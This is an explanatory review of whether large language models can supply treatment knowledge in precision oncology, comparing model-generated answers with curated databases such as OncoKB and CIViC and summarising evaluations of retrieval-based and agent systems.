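# Generative AI as a Source of Treatment Knowledge in Precision Oncology, and What Users Should Require of It

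## How a tumor's genetic changes lead to a treatment choice

Precision oncology means choosing a cancer treatment based on the molecular features of the individual tumor. Cancers grow because their cells have acquired changes in DNA, and many newer drugs act on the protein that one particular change has altered. Such a drug can shrink one patient's tumor and do nothing for another patient whose cancer looks the same under a microscope. Oncologists therefore have a laboratory sequence the tumor, which means reading some or all of its DNA. They then look for an alteration (a specific genetic change, also called a variant or mutation) that points to a drug or rules one out.

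Someone still has to know what each alteration means for treatment, and that information is scattered across trial reports, drug labels, guidelines and databases. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can answer questions about all this information in seconds. Whether clinicians can rely on the answers depends on what work the answers would replace.

### Two patients

Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, their test of LLMs on drug resistance, use two alterations that make the difficulty concrete.

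One patient has leukemia with the alteration ABL1 T315I. ABL1 is the gene, and T315I means that the amino acid isoleucine (I) replaces threonine (T) at position 315 of its protein. The drug imatinib blocks this protein to treat leukemias that depend on ABL1, but it does not work against T315I. Ponatinib blocks the same protein and does work against T315I. A clinician who looked up only "leukemia, ABL1" could easily choose imatinib.

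The other patient has lung cancer with EGFR L858R, a change in a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell. This tumor may respond to an EGFR inhibitor, a drug that blocks the receptor, but the alteration is less decisive in this case. The patient may already have taken an EGFR inhibitor and the cancer may have progressed (grown or spread) despite it, in which case the same drug would probably not help. The patient may also be too ill for the treatment. Neither can be determined from the tumor's DNA.

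### From the sequencing report to a recommendation

First, software compares the tumor's DNA with a reference genome and records every difference. A single patient can have thousands, according to *How to Read a Next-Generation Sequencing Report for AML and MDS?*, a guide for blood specialists. Many of them are harmless and inherited. In *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation and Reporting of Sequence Variants*, Li, Datto and colleagues (2017) advise laboratories that have no healthy tissue for comparison to filter out differences with a frequency above 1% in the general population. They also urge care with the population databases used for this filtering, because those databases contain some well-known cancer alterations.

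Tumor specialists next look up what the specific alteration does, since two changes in the same gene may have opposite effects. The Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute, distinguishes alterations that switch a gene's function on, switch it off, leave it unchanged, or have an unknown effect. Software that predicts the effect from the DNA sequence is a weak substitute for evidence. Li and colleagues point out that several such programs give conflicting or even benign results for BRAF V600E, a classic cancer-driving alteration, and they tell laboratories never to base a clinical decision on these predictions alone.

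The specialist grades the evidence that links the alteration to a drug, then checks whether the drug suits the patient. *Making sense of commercial genomic reports in oncology* (Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun, 2026) describes this check as a separate step in a private practice in Jordan. The check covers earlier treatment, performance status (a rating of how well the patient manages daily life), access to the drug and the patient's wishes.

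One of Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun's patients, a 75-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer, had to stop chemotherapy after two cycles because of its toxicity. Sequencing found extra copies of the gene KIT. The commercial report listed several drugs that block KIT, all approved only for other cancers. Public databases had no treatment evidence specific to pancreatic cancer, and a literature search found case reports and small series. Her performance status was still good and imatinib was available locally, so the clinicians gave it to her, and her disease stayed stable for five months. A single case cannot show that the drug worked, and Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun present it only to illustrate the reasoning. It does show that a recommendation can depend heavily on information outside the sequencing report.

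### Grades of evidence

Li and colleagues wrote their guideline for three professional societies, one for molecular pathologists (AMP), one for cancer doctors (ASCO) and one for pathologists in general (CAP), so oncologists call its categories the AMP/ASCO/CAP tiers. Tier I (strong clinical significance) contains alterations with level A or B evidence, and tier II (potential clinical significance) contains those with level C or D evidence. Tier III contains alterations of unknown significance, and tier IV contains benign or likely benign ones.

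The letters cause some confusion, because other scales reuse them with different meanings. Ashrafi and Daneshjou, for instance, converted the grades of five databases to a common A to D scale that follows the logic of the guideline without copying its definitions:

| Level | AMP/ASCO/CAP guideline, for treatments | Ashrafi and Daneshjou's common scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | Approved drug or professional guideline for this cancer | Validated or guideline-supported |
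| B | Well-powered studies with expert consensus | Clinical evidence |
| C | Approved drug for a different cancer, or an entry criterion for a trial | Case report |
| D | Preclinical studies | Preclinical evidence only |

An evidence level measures how strong the evidence is, not whether it predicts response or resistance. BRAF V600E predicts that melanoma will respond to vemurafenib, and KRAS alterations predict that colorectal cancer will resist antibodies against EGFR. Li and colleagues place both at level A.

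OncoKB, a widely used database, grades evidence of drug sensitivity and drug resistance separately. *Comprehensive Molecular Profiling of Colorectal Cancer With Situs Inversus Totalis* lists the sensitivity levels as 1 to 4. Level 1 means that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognizes the alteration as a predictor of response to an approved drug in this cancer. Level 2 means that professional guidelines recognize it as a standard-care predictor. Level 3A means that there is compelling clinical evidence in this cancer, and 3B means that the alteration is a standard or experimental predictor of response in another cancer. Level 4 means that there is compelling biological evidence. For resistance, R1 covers alterations that drug labels or guidelines link to resistance, and R2 covers those with convincing clinical evidence but no such recognition in labels or guidelines.

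The same alteration can have both kinds of grade. In OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* (2024), KRAS G12C in colorectal cancer was Level 1 for adagrasib combined with cetuximab and R1 for cetuximab alone. A resistance grade could also affect the lung cancer patient's treatment. OncoKB grades L792H, another EGFR alteration, as R2 for the EGFR inhibitor osimertinib, so finding it alongside L858R in a second sequencing would weaken the case for that drug.

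The word "actionable" does not show most of these distinctions. *A nationwide comprehensive genomic profiling and molecular tumor board platform*, a Belgian study, counted everything in tiers I and II as actionable, so the label covers both an approved drug and a laboratory finding.

### Who maintains the knowledge

OncoKB belongs to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Its curators, mostly graduate students and research or clinical fellows, draft the entries. A committee of the hospital's physicians must agree on each evidence level, and an alteration gets no level if they cannot reach consensus. A staff member who did not write the entry reviews it before release. The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB* describes these procedures. The agency granted OncoKB partial recognition in October 2021, the first for a database of this kind, according to Memorial Sloan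 Kettering's *A Milestone for Precision Oncology*. The recognition covers only the tab that links alterations to the FDA's own evidence levels. It does not cover the procedures behind OncoKB's treatment options, which a clinician would consult when choosing a drug.

CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is a crowdsourced, public-domain database that began at Washington University in St. Louis. Anyone may contribute. Trained editors check submissions and may not approve their own, so at least two people have reviewed every accepted entry. In *CIViCdb 2022*, Krysiak, Danos and colleagues (2022) counted 9,127 evidence items in August of that year, of which editors had accepted 4,022. Contributors were submitting items faster than the 32 editors could review them.

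The Molecular Oncology Almanac comes from Eliezer Van Allen and Brendan Reardon at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. According to Dana-Farber, its database covers more than 70 cancer types and nearly 180 therapies and grades evidence at six levels, from inferential to FDA-approved. Dana-Farber says the almanac also includes an algorithm that interprets a patient's whole molecular profile.

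These knowledge bases overlap less than one might expect. Ashrafi and Daneshjou checked 312 cases in which CIViC links an alteration to drug resistance against OncoKB, which had assessed 175 of them and assigned a resistance level to only 41. Much of the gap comes from weak evidence, since OncoKB corroborated 12 of 40 cases at CIViC's level B and 8 of 143 at level D. The absence of an R1 or R2 level in OncoKB also does not contradict CIViC. Still, the databases differ enough that users have to choose which one to treat as the authority.

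The entries also need careful reading because curators often write the conditions on a resistance claim in prose, and a program that reads only the structured fields misses them. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou first extracted resistance entries automatically, their results listed ponatinib as a drug to avoid for the ABL1 T315I mutation, which ponatinib is used to treat.

OncoKB's content also changes over time. It added fifteen Level 1 and eight Level 2 treatments during 2025, according to OncoKB's *Data Release v6.1* (2026). In March 2026, OncoKB (2026) raised extra copies of the gene ERBB2 in small bowel cancer from Level 3A to Level 2, after a guideline added two drug combinations for it.

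### Molecular tumor boards

In larger hospitals, a panel of specialists called a molecular tumor board interprets the genetics of a patient's tumor and recommends treatment. The board at the cancer center in Augsburg, Germany, takes patients with advanced or rare cancers who have run out of standard options. Its oncologists, pathologists, molecular pathologists, geneticists and bioinformaticians meet weekly.

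*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) timed the preparation there. Experienced oncologists needed a median of 34.7 minutes per case to review the data, search the literature and write a proposal. Specialists must repeat this work for every case because the answer depends on the exact alteration, the cancer type and the treatment so far. *Knowledge bases and software support for variant interpretation in precision oncology* describes the annotation and ranking of alterations as the bottleneck, because laboratories can scale up sequencing but interpreters must still search several resources that sometimes conflict.

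Schmutz and colleagues note that tumor boards have no universal rules for evaluating molecular data. Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun cite an American analysis in which independent expert panels given identical data reached full or partial agreement in about 79% of cases. A board's decision is the best available reference for many patients, but another board might decide differently. Many clinicians have no board to ask, especially in poorer countries, where sequencing has spread faster than the expertise to interpret it.

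### Two kinds of knowledge

A treatment choice depends on statements about alterations and drugs, and on facts about the patient. Decision-relevant knowledge refers only to the first kind, and means a statement, with its evidence, that could change which treatment a particular patient is offered. For example, "ABL1 T315I makes imatinib ineffective, and ponatinib still works" is decision-relevant, but "ABL1 lies on chromosome 9" is not, because it doesn't affect which treatment is offered.

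Choosing a treatment also requires knowledge about the patient that databases of alterations don't contain, such as the fact that their cancer progressed on an EGFR inhibitor last spring. This information is in the health record, often as free text, and a computer can use it only if somebody has defined what counts as progression (such definitions are called computable phenotypes). Even if the knowledge about alterations is perfect, a recommendation can be wrong because knowledge about the patient is missing, and the reverse is also true.

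Ashrafi and Daneshjou tested AI models by giving them the cancer, the alteration and a proposed drug, but no treatment history or performance status. Their scores therefore measure whether a model's answers agree with what curators know about resistance, not whether it can choose a treatment for the lung cancer patient.

### What a language model does

An LLM is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. In *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, Truhn and Kather (2026) give the example of an unfinished sentence about untreated prostate cancer, "the PSA level is", where PSA is a blood marker for the disease. The model learns to rate "elevated" as more probable than "low". Likewise, after a description of metastatic colorectal cancer with a BRAF V600E mutation, the likely continuation is a treatment that includes a BRAF inhibitor. The model acquires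 a good deal of medical knowledge this way, without anyone entering it as facts.

The same process explains why a model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones. The model produces a probable continuation whether or not its training text contained the answer. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Truhn and Kather add that most training methods still do not reward a model for declining to answer when information is missing. A model's built-in knowledge also stops at the end of its training, so one that finished training before March 2026 could not have learned of the change for small bowel cancer unless its developers let it fetch current sources before answering.

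A great deal of medical text mentions leukemia, ABL1 and imatinib together, but far less discusses T315I. A model that relied on the common association would recommend imatinib for the leukemia patient in confident prose, which could be harmful. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models do this.

### Scoring the answers

Many of those experiments report precision, recall and F1. Suppose experts have settled on ten correct treatments across a group of patients. A model proposes eight treatments, and six of them are on the experts' list. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that are correct, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the correct treatments that the model found, 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

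F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays low when either part is low. A model that proposed a hundred treatments and so caught all ten correct ones would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of about 0.18. What F1 cannot register is harm. Imatinib for the T315I patient counts as one wrong proposal, and so does a superfluous suggestion that any oncologist would cross out at a glance. (Precision here is a statistical term and has nothing to do with the "precision" in precision oncology.)

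### The question in dispute

Clinicians, hospitals and developers disagree about where the knowledge behind a treatment choice should come from when an LLM is involved. Some would let the model supply it, because a model can link literature, guidelines, trial protocols and patient data. *Implementing generative artificial intelligence in precision oncology* (2026) describes this prospect, with human review built in. Others would keep expert-curated databases and guidelines as the authority and let a model at most find and summarize what they contain. A third group would have a tool's future users first write down what it must do and how well, then test it against that list before it influences any patient's care.

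## The case for letting AI models supply treatment knowledge

People who want AI models to supply treatment knowledge start from how much there is to read. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, lists more than 38 million articles, according to *Inferring Drug–Gene Relationships in Cancer Using Literature-Augmented Large Language Models*. Guidelines condense this literature, but they change often. *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a major American publisher of cancer guidelines, made 241 updates across 88 guidelines in 2024. It also reports an estimate that about 25% of patients with colorectal cancer receive a first treatment that departs from guidelines. Some of those departures will have had good reasons, but others probably happened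 because a doctor missed something. Dougherty, in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, counts more than 100 approved precision cancer drugs and quotes the computational biologist Helena Jun, who heard from clinicians that catching up with new approvals is "far from seamless".

Expert help is also scarce. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) describe how rising case volumes are putting pressure on boards. Access to specialist boards for blood cancers is increasingly uneven, according to *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, which introduces a system called HemaGuide. HemaGuide takes a median of 39 seconds per case, while the manual work for a molecular board usually takes hours. In a simulated exercise, junior doctors who used it matched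 a tumor board's decision nearly as often as senior doctors did.

For a patient at a clinic without a tumor board, the alternative to a model is whatever one oncologist can look up between appointments. This is the main reason to take the proposal seriously even if models make mistakes, since an oncologist working alone makes them too.

The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Sundberg Malek et al., 2025) cites a global analysis in which tumor boards took a median of 38.4 days per case (range 12.4 to 86). But that figure includes the laboratory analysis of the tumor, which a language model cannot shorten.

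### How a model looks things up

Few advocates want clinicians to rely on what a model learned in training. Truhn and Kather think such a stand-alone model has limited clinical use because its knowledge is fixed. They propose connecting the model to outside sources, usually by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers.

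*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in enough detail to follow step by step. Suppose a clinician asked such a system about the leukemia patient with ABL1 T315I.

Someone has to index the sources before anyone can ask a question. Ferber and colleagues collected about 6,800 documents from six sources, including the guidelines of the American and European oncology societies. They cut the text into overlapping pieces of 128 to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An embedding model, which is a separate program, then converted each piece into a list of 3,072 numbers that work like coordinates, so passages with similar meanings lie close together.

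The next step turns the case into a search. The LLM breaks the clinician's question into as many as twelve narrower ones, such as which drugs work against T315I and which drugs the patient has already taken. The embedding model converts each narrower question into numbers as well, and software compares them with every stored passage. If *a* is the list of numbers for the question and *b* the list for a passage, then

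cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which roughly means the texts are unrelated.

The software then fetches the 40 closest passages for each narrower question, but a close passage may not answer the question. Ferber and colleagues give the example of the question "Which drug is approved for NSCLC?" (non-small cell lung cancer) and a guideline sentence stating that drug A is *not* approved for that cancer. The two score as very similar because they share nearly all their content. A second program therefore reorders the 40 passages by how well they fit the question and keeps the best ten.

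Finally, the LLM receives the case, the question and the numbered passages, and writes an answer. Ferber and colleagues instructed the model to cite a passage at least every two sentences and then to compare its sentences with the passages it had cited.

Knowledge bases such as CIViC allow a more direct method because their entries have separate fields for the alteration, the cancer and the drug. *CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) describes a connection that lets a model query those fields through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to outside software. When a user asks about EZH2 Y646F in follicular lymphoma, the model picks out the alteration and the disease, and the connecting software sends CIViC a prewritten query. CIViC returns the matching entries with their evidence levels and links, and the model summarizes them. The developers wrote the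 queries themselves because the model they tried in early tests, Claude Sonnet 4, often got field names wrong when it composed its own.

### What an agent adds

In plain RAG, the software fetches the passages and the LLM only writes the answer, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains. In an agent, the model's output determines what to do next. The agent can search, read the result, search again, and run other programs, called tools.

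Tools help most where a task has an exact answer. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment in which purpose-built calculators cut GPT-based agents' error rate on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8%. The review sensibly concludes that validated tools should do the computing while the language model chooses the tool and explains the result.

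In oncology, the outside programs can also supply facts about the tumor. One of Ferber and colleagues' fictional patients had a suspected BRAF alteration. The agent ran an image model that predicts BRAF status from a microscope slide, and the prediction supported this. It then sent the gene and the alteration to OncoKB, which returned drug options with their evidence levels.

### The Molecular Oncology Almanac experiment

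Van Allen's group at Dana-Farber tested whether its almanac could improve an LLM's answers. Clinicians can already search the almanac, but Dougherty describes its interface as rigid and says they must still digest and interpret the output. *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* (Jun, Tanaka et al., 2026) therefore compared an LLM connected to the almanac with the LLM alone. Each query described a patient's situation, and the system had to name approved drugs that fit it.

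GPT-4o, the best of the commercial models Jun tried, was right in 85.9% to 89.3% of cases without the almanac, depending on how complex the prompt was. With the almanac, accuracy rose to as much as 95% on synthetic queries, which the researchers wrote. The group also asked oncologists at Dana-Farber and other Boston-area hospitals for questions they would really ask. The combined system was 93% accurate on about 100 of these.

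Judging by the best scores on the synthetic queries, the almanac cut the error rate roughly in half, from about 11% to 5%. The result on clinicians' queries is more convincing because the researchers did not choose the wording. But with only about 100 queries, a score of 93% is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 86% to 97%.

An earlier version, the preprint *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, reports quite different numbers. It scored answers on 234 relationships between a therapy and a biomarker (a measurable feature, such as an alteration, that predicts how a tumor will respond). It counted both exact matches and partial matches, where only some of the answer agrees with the reference. The LLM alone reached 54% to 69%, compared with 73% to 85% when it retrieved from an unstructured version of the database and 91% to 99% when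 it retrieved from a structured one.

The gap between the two baselines is too large to be chance, so the team probably changed the prompts, the queries or the scoring between versions. It matters because the almanac adds more than 20 percentage points in the preprint but 6 to 9 in the published study.

The preprint also shows how much the results depend on the format of the source. Moving from the unstructured to the structured database raised precision from 49.0% to 79.9% and F1 from 55.7% to 84.4%. Even with the structured database, about one in five drugs the system proposed was not in the reference answer, which a clinician who saw only the headline accuracy would not expect.

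The experiment also leaves out most of the steps between an approved drug and a patient. Dana-Farber reports that the almanac's algorithm, which needs no LLM, identified treatments that patients received in 47% of cases in a prospective trial cohort. A model could reproduce the almanac perfectly and still not name the treatment that doctors and patients chose. The group calls its tool suitable for research only, and Van Allen wants such systems tested in clinical trials before anyone uses them in care.

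### Ferber's agent and its predecessor

Ferber and colleagues gave a January 2024 version of GPT-4 more resources. Besides the 6,800 documents, the agent could use OncoKB, PubMed, Google, a calculator, programs that interpret or measure tumors on scans, and image models that predict three molecular features from microscope slides. The team wrote cases for 20 fictional patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, and attached real images. Before the test, clinicians listed 109 specific things that good answers should contain, such as "FOLFOX and bevacizumab" rather than just "chemotherapy".

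GPT-4 alone produced 30.3% of the 109 items, and the agent produced 87.2% (95 items). Four clinicians with oncology expertise judged all 245 statements in the agent's answers and rated 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful.

The jump from 30.3% to 87.2% is not a measure of treatment knowledge alone. GPT-4 without tools could not measure the scans or examine the slides, so it often could not tell whether a tumor was growing. Ferber and colleagues note that it sometimes replied that it could not solve the case and gave hypothetical answers, which is reasonable without the data. The comparison does show that a model can gather missing facts about a patient and use them, which is an important part of the job, but it does not show how much of the gain came from OncoKB and the guidelines.

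The choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-4 made 87.5% of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. Llama-3 70B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, made 39.1%, and Mixtral 8x7B made 7.8%. Ferber and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patient data under current rules because it runs on a company's servers, so at the time the models that hospitals could use privately failed most of the required tool calls. This obstacle seems to have become smaller since then, as HemaGuide runs locally on ordinary hardware.

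*Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support in Precision Oncology* (Lammert, Dreyer et al., 2024) describes MEREDITH, an earlier German system built on Google's Gemini Pro and tested on ten fictional cases. MEREDITH proposed a median of four treatment options per case, compared with two from the experts of a molecular tumor board, and 94.7% of its suggestions agreed with expert recommendations. The first version searched only PubMed. The team then used the board's feedback to add trial databases, approval status and guidelines, and the wording of the answers moved closer to the board's (from 0.71 to 0.76 on a similarity scale). Since the same board guided the improvements and supplied the reference answers, the final score partly measures how well the developers fitted the system to that board. The extra options also included treatments with only preclinical support,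 so the longer list is not necessarily better.

### What a few invented patients can show

Small test sets can miss serious errors that are rare. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in a share *p* of patients, the chance that a test on *n* patients contains no such mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the mistake affects one patient in twenty, a test with ten cases misses it about 60% of the time, a test with twenty cases about 36% of the time, and a test with 100 cases less than 1% of the time.

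The ordinary scores are also uncertain because the samples are small. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports a prospective trial of two local models on 17 real patients. One model named the same first treatment as the board in 6 of the 17 cases (95% confidence interval 14% to 62%). Ferber and colleagues ran each of their 20 cases only once and describe their work as a proof of concept.

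Fictional patients raise a different concern, because whoever writes the case decides which facts matter and includes them. Real records are long, and the important fact may be in a note from three years ago. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* tested models from the DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families on data from more than four medical institutions. Clinicians gave the models' case summaries average scores between 3.57 and 4.59 out of 5, but the models' treatment recommendations averaged only 2.0 to 3.6.

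Multiple-choice questions can also overstate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 with a plain prompt scored 93.6% on multiple-choice questions about cancers with microsatellite instability (a defect in DNA repair), but 71.6% when it had to answer freely, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*. Clinicians ask open questions, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Retrieval helped most on these open questions, which supports the advocates' case.

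The best recent result on real patients comes from Lyu and colleagues at the University of Florida. They started with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and continued its training on 282 billion tokens of biomedical text, more than half of it from the university's own clinical records. They also trained it to search the NCCN guidelines while it wrote. The resulting system, GatorOnco, drafted plans for 79 patients with colorectal cancer whose cases it had not seen in training. Five oncologists then rated these plans without knowing who or what had written them:

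| Dimension (out of 5) | GatorOnco | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 |
| Agreement with current guidelines | 4.04 | 3.98 |
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 |

The unadapted Llama model scored 2.72 on safety. The study is much better evidence than a set of invented cases, and it supports the claim that a system with access to guidelines can write plans that specialists respect. But the oncologists' plans came from clinical notes, which doctors write quickly and for colleagues, so the advantage over them in completeness and readability may not mean much. The raters and the training cases also came from the same health system. The plans mainly covered surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, for which guidelines are detailed, rather than rare alterations with thin evidence, where clinicians most need help.

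### The reply to "models hallucinate"

Advocates accept that language models make things up. They argue that retrieval makes this rarer by giving the model the relevant text, and that it lets clinicians check the model's claims against the cited sources.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues provide the clearest support for the claim that errors become rarer. They drew 100 combinations of an alteration, a cancer and a drug from CIViC and asked GPT-5 what the evidence supported. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.30 alone and 0.95 when connected to CIViC. The connected model took about 43 seconds per question, no longer than the model alone. When GPT-5 instead browsed the CIViC website as a person would, its accuracy was 0.83, but it took about seven minutes per question.

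However, the test measured how well answers matched CIViC's contents, and GPT-5 alone had no access to CIViC. Most of GPT-5's errors were omissions. It missed 65 of the 108 links that CIViC supports, usually by answering that there was no evidence. The experiment therefore shows that a model can accurately report what a database contains, which is valuable, but it cannot show that the database is right or that a model without it would choose bad treatments.

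Traceability has a weaker record. Ferber and colleagues' clinicians checked all 257 citations in the agent's answers and found that 194 supported the accompanying statement, 59 were unrelated to it and 4 contradicted it. Most of the statements were nevertheless correct, so the agent often gave a right answer with a wrong reference. Checking such a reference takes a clinician's time without showing whether to trust the answer.

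Berman and colleagues had worse results with a weaker model. They connected the smallest version of Llama 2 to PubMed and asked it for treatments for past patients of the tumor board in Tübingen, Germany. About 17% of the references in its answers did not exist. Board members judged 87% of the real articles irrelevant when the software wrote the queries, and 68% when a clinician wrote them. One answer explained resistance to drugs against HER2 by citing an unrelated 1999 article about the crystal structure of a protein. Berman and colleagues conclude that much of the text must have come from the model's training rather than the retrieved articles. So a citation in a RAG system's answer does not prove that the answer came from the cited text.

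Retrieval can make answers less accurate even when it makes them easier to check. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers to medical questions factually correct without retrieval and 62.0% with a conventional retrieval step. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024) reports a test on 100 questions about eye disease in which retrieval raised the score for attributing claims to evidence from 1.86 to 2.48 but lowered the accuracy score from 3.52 to 3.23.

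The large gains came from structured, curated sources (the almanac and CIViC), while the losses came from searches through large collections of text. *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering, although its setups also differed in the underlying model, so the guidelines may not account for all of the improvement. If this pattern is real, it counts against the hope that a model could read the whole literature for the clinician. The narrower task of looking up entries that experts have already selected seems to work.

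### When the source has no answer, or the search finds the wrong one

When Jun and colleagues examined their system's errors, they found that the model sometimes invented a drug when the almanac contained no approved one for the patient. After they lowered a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words, its output indicated that no approved option had been found. It is encouraging that the fix was simple, but it also means that the same system, using the same source, could either disclose the gap or fabricate a drug depending on a setting that no clinician would see.

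Gaps of this kind are common. OncoKB had not assessed many of the resistance cases that Ashrafi and Daneshjou took from CIViC, so a model connected only to OncoKB would find nothing about them. It is useful for a clinician to know that the source has no entry, but a model can easily turn this into a claim that no evidence exists.

A search that returns the wrong entry is harder to notice, because the answer will still cite a real source. Berman and colleagues searched PubMed for the type of cancer and the gene, as in "Occult metastatic melanoma NRAS". The same kind of search for the leukemia patient would include "ABL1" but not T315I, and would mostly return articles about imatinib. Berman and colleagues suggest specifying the alteration more precisely.

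Software that does include the alteration can still confuse it with a similar one. The CIViC connection matches the user's spelling to the database's names by comparing pairs of neighboring characters. The score, called Dice's coefficient, is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names. "T315I" contains the pairs T3, 31, 15 and 5I, and "T315A" contains T3, 31, 15 and 5A. They share three pairs and score (2 × 3) / 8 = 0.75, although they describe different changes in the protein. When the database lists the right alteration, the exact name scores 1 and is chosen. When it does not, a program that always takes the best match, with no minimum score, could return the evidence for a different alteration.

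Sometimes the missing fact is about the patient. One patient in Berman and colleagues' cases had a tumor where the esophagus meets the stomach, with extra copies of ERBB2. The board recommended trastuzumab deruxtecan, partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab. The query contained only the diagnosis and the gene, so the model could not take the earlier treatment into account.

Even a correct entry may not lead to an available drug. CIViC's evidence for EZH2 Y646F in follicular lymphoma includes sensitivity to tazemetostat, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention that the drug has since left the market. A model can summarize the trials accurately, with working links to each, and still point a clinician toward a treatment the patient cannot get.

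## The case for keeping curated sources as the authority

The case for keeping databases and guidelines as the authority starts with the reader's ability to check them. A clinician who reads about tazemetostat in CIViC can open the trial behind the entry, see how old it is, and learn with one more search that the drug has left the market. If a model gives the same recommendation from memory, the clinician has no source to open. Curated sources also contain errors, but a reader can trace them to their origin.

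### What comes with a curated claim

CIViC stores a claim such as "ABL1 T315I makes leukemia resistant to imatinib" as an evidence item. Each item comes from a peer-reviewed publication or a meeting abstract and links back to it (CIViC, *Curating Evidence*). It also carries an evidence level, from A (established) to E (inferential), and one to five stars for the quality of the published evidence (*CIViC is a community knowledgebase for expert crowdsourcing the clinical interpretation*, 2017). Databases also date their releases. OncoKB raised its grade for extra copies of ERBB2 in small bowel cancer from Level 3A in March 2026, but a clinician who relied on Level 3A in February can still show that it was the grade at the time.

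Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model slightly for each passage of text, and the model keeps no list of the documents behind a particular statement. If a user asks for a source, the model may invent one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a test in mental health research in which models fabricated references most often on the most specialized and least visible topics. Rare alterations are topics of this kind, and they are also the ones clinicians most need to look up.

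Guidelines have identifiable people behind them. NCCN chooses its panels from its member hospitals, usually with no more than one person from each, and tries to include every core specialty and a patient advocate. It describes the guidelines as a work in progress, offers no warranty and disclaims responsibility for their use, so the panel is answerable only in a weaker sense than being liable. Known people wrote the recommendation, a doctor can challenge them, and a correction reaches everyone who uses the guideline. Nobody can find and correct a faulty statement about imatinib inside a language model in the same way.

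Oncologists also treat patients from memory, without a citation for every drug, but they sign the prescription and can explain it to a colleague. Hospitals don't rely on any one doctor's memory for rare alterations, which is why they have tumor boards.

### Reasoning engines and knowledge databases

Truhn, Reis-Filho and Kather (2023) state this position in the title of their paper, *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines, not knowledge databases*. In practice, software gives the model the relevant entries and the patient's notes, and the model works out how they relate. For the leukemia patient, it would receive the entry on T315I and a note that the patient is taking imatinib, and would point out the conflict.

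The strongest evidence for this division of labor is the experiment in which GPT-5 became far more accurate once it could query CIViC. CIViC also records studies that fail to support a claim, and the test had labels for opposing and contradictory evidence. Without the database, GPT-5 never used either label, according to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. A clinician who asked it about a drug that had failed in a trial would probably have been told that there was no evidence or that the evidence was favorable.

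A model can't rely on curated sources alone, because it needs some background knowledge to use them. Older papers call vemurafenib PLX4032 and midostaurin PKC412, for example, and a reader who doesn't know this will miss the evidence in those papers. A workable rule lets the model use what it learned in training to find and understand a source, but never to supply the treatment claim.

### Can a model supply the grade from memory?

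Curated entries state how strong the evidence for an alteration is, and a model that could do this reliably would provide at least part of what they offer. Lin, Kao and colleagues (2025) tested this at Taipei Veterans General Hospital in *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*. They used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Qwen 2.5 (72B). Each question gave a gene, an alteration and a cancer type, such as EGFR L858R in non-small cell lung cancer, and asked for the right evidence category. Each model received every question 100 times.

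The questions came from 625 graded associations in OncoKB, 4,426 in CIViC, and 10,506 alterations in the hospital's own sequencing reports from 612 patients. The testing company had classified the alterations as clinically relevant or of unknown significance. The last column below gives the score a program would get by always choosing the most common answer, calculated from the group sizes Lin and colleagues report.

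| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or unknown (patient reports) | 73% | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Evidence level in OncoKB | 34% | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Evidence level in CIViC | 19% | 12% | 25% | 35% |

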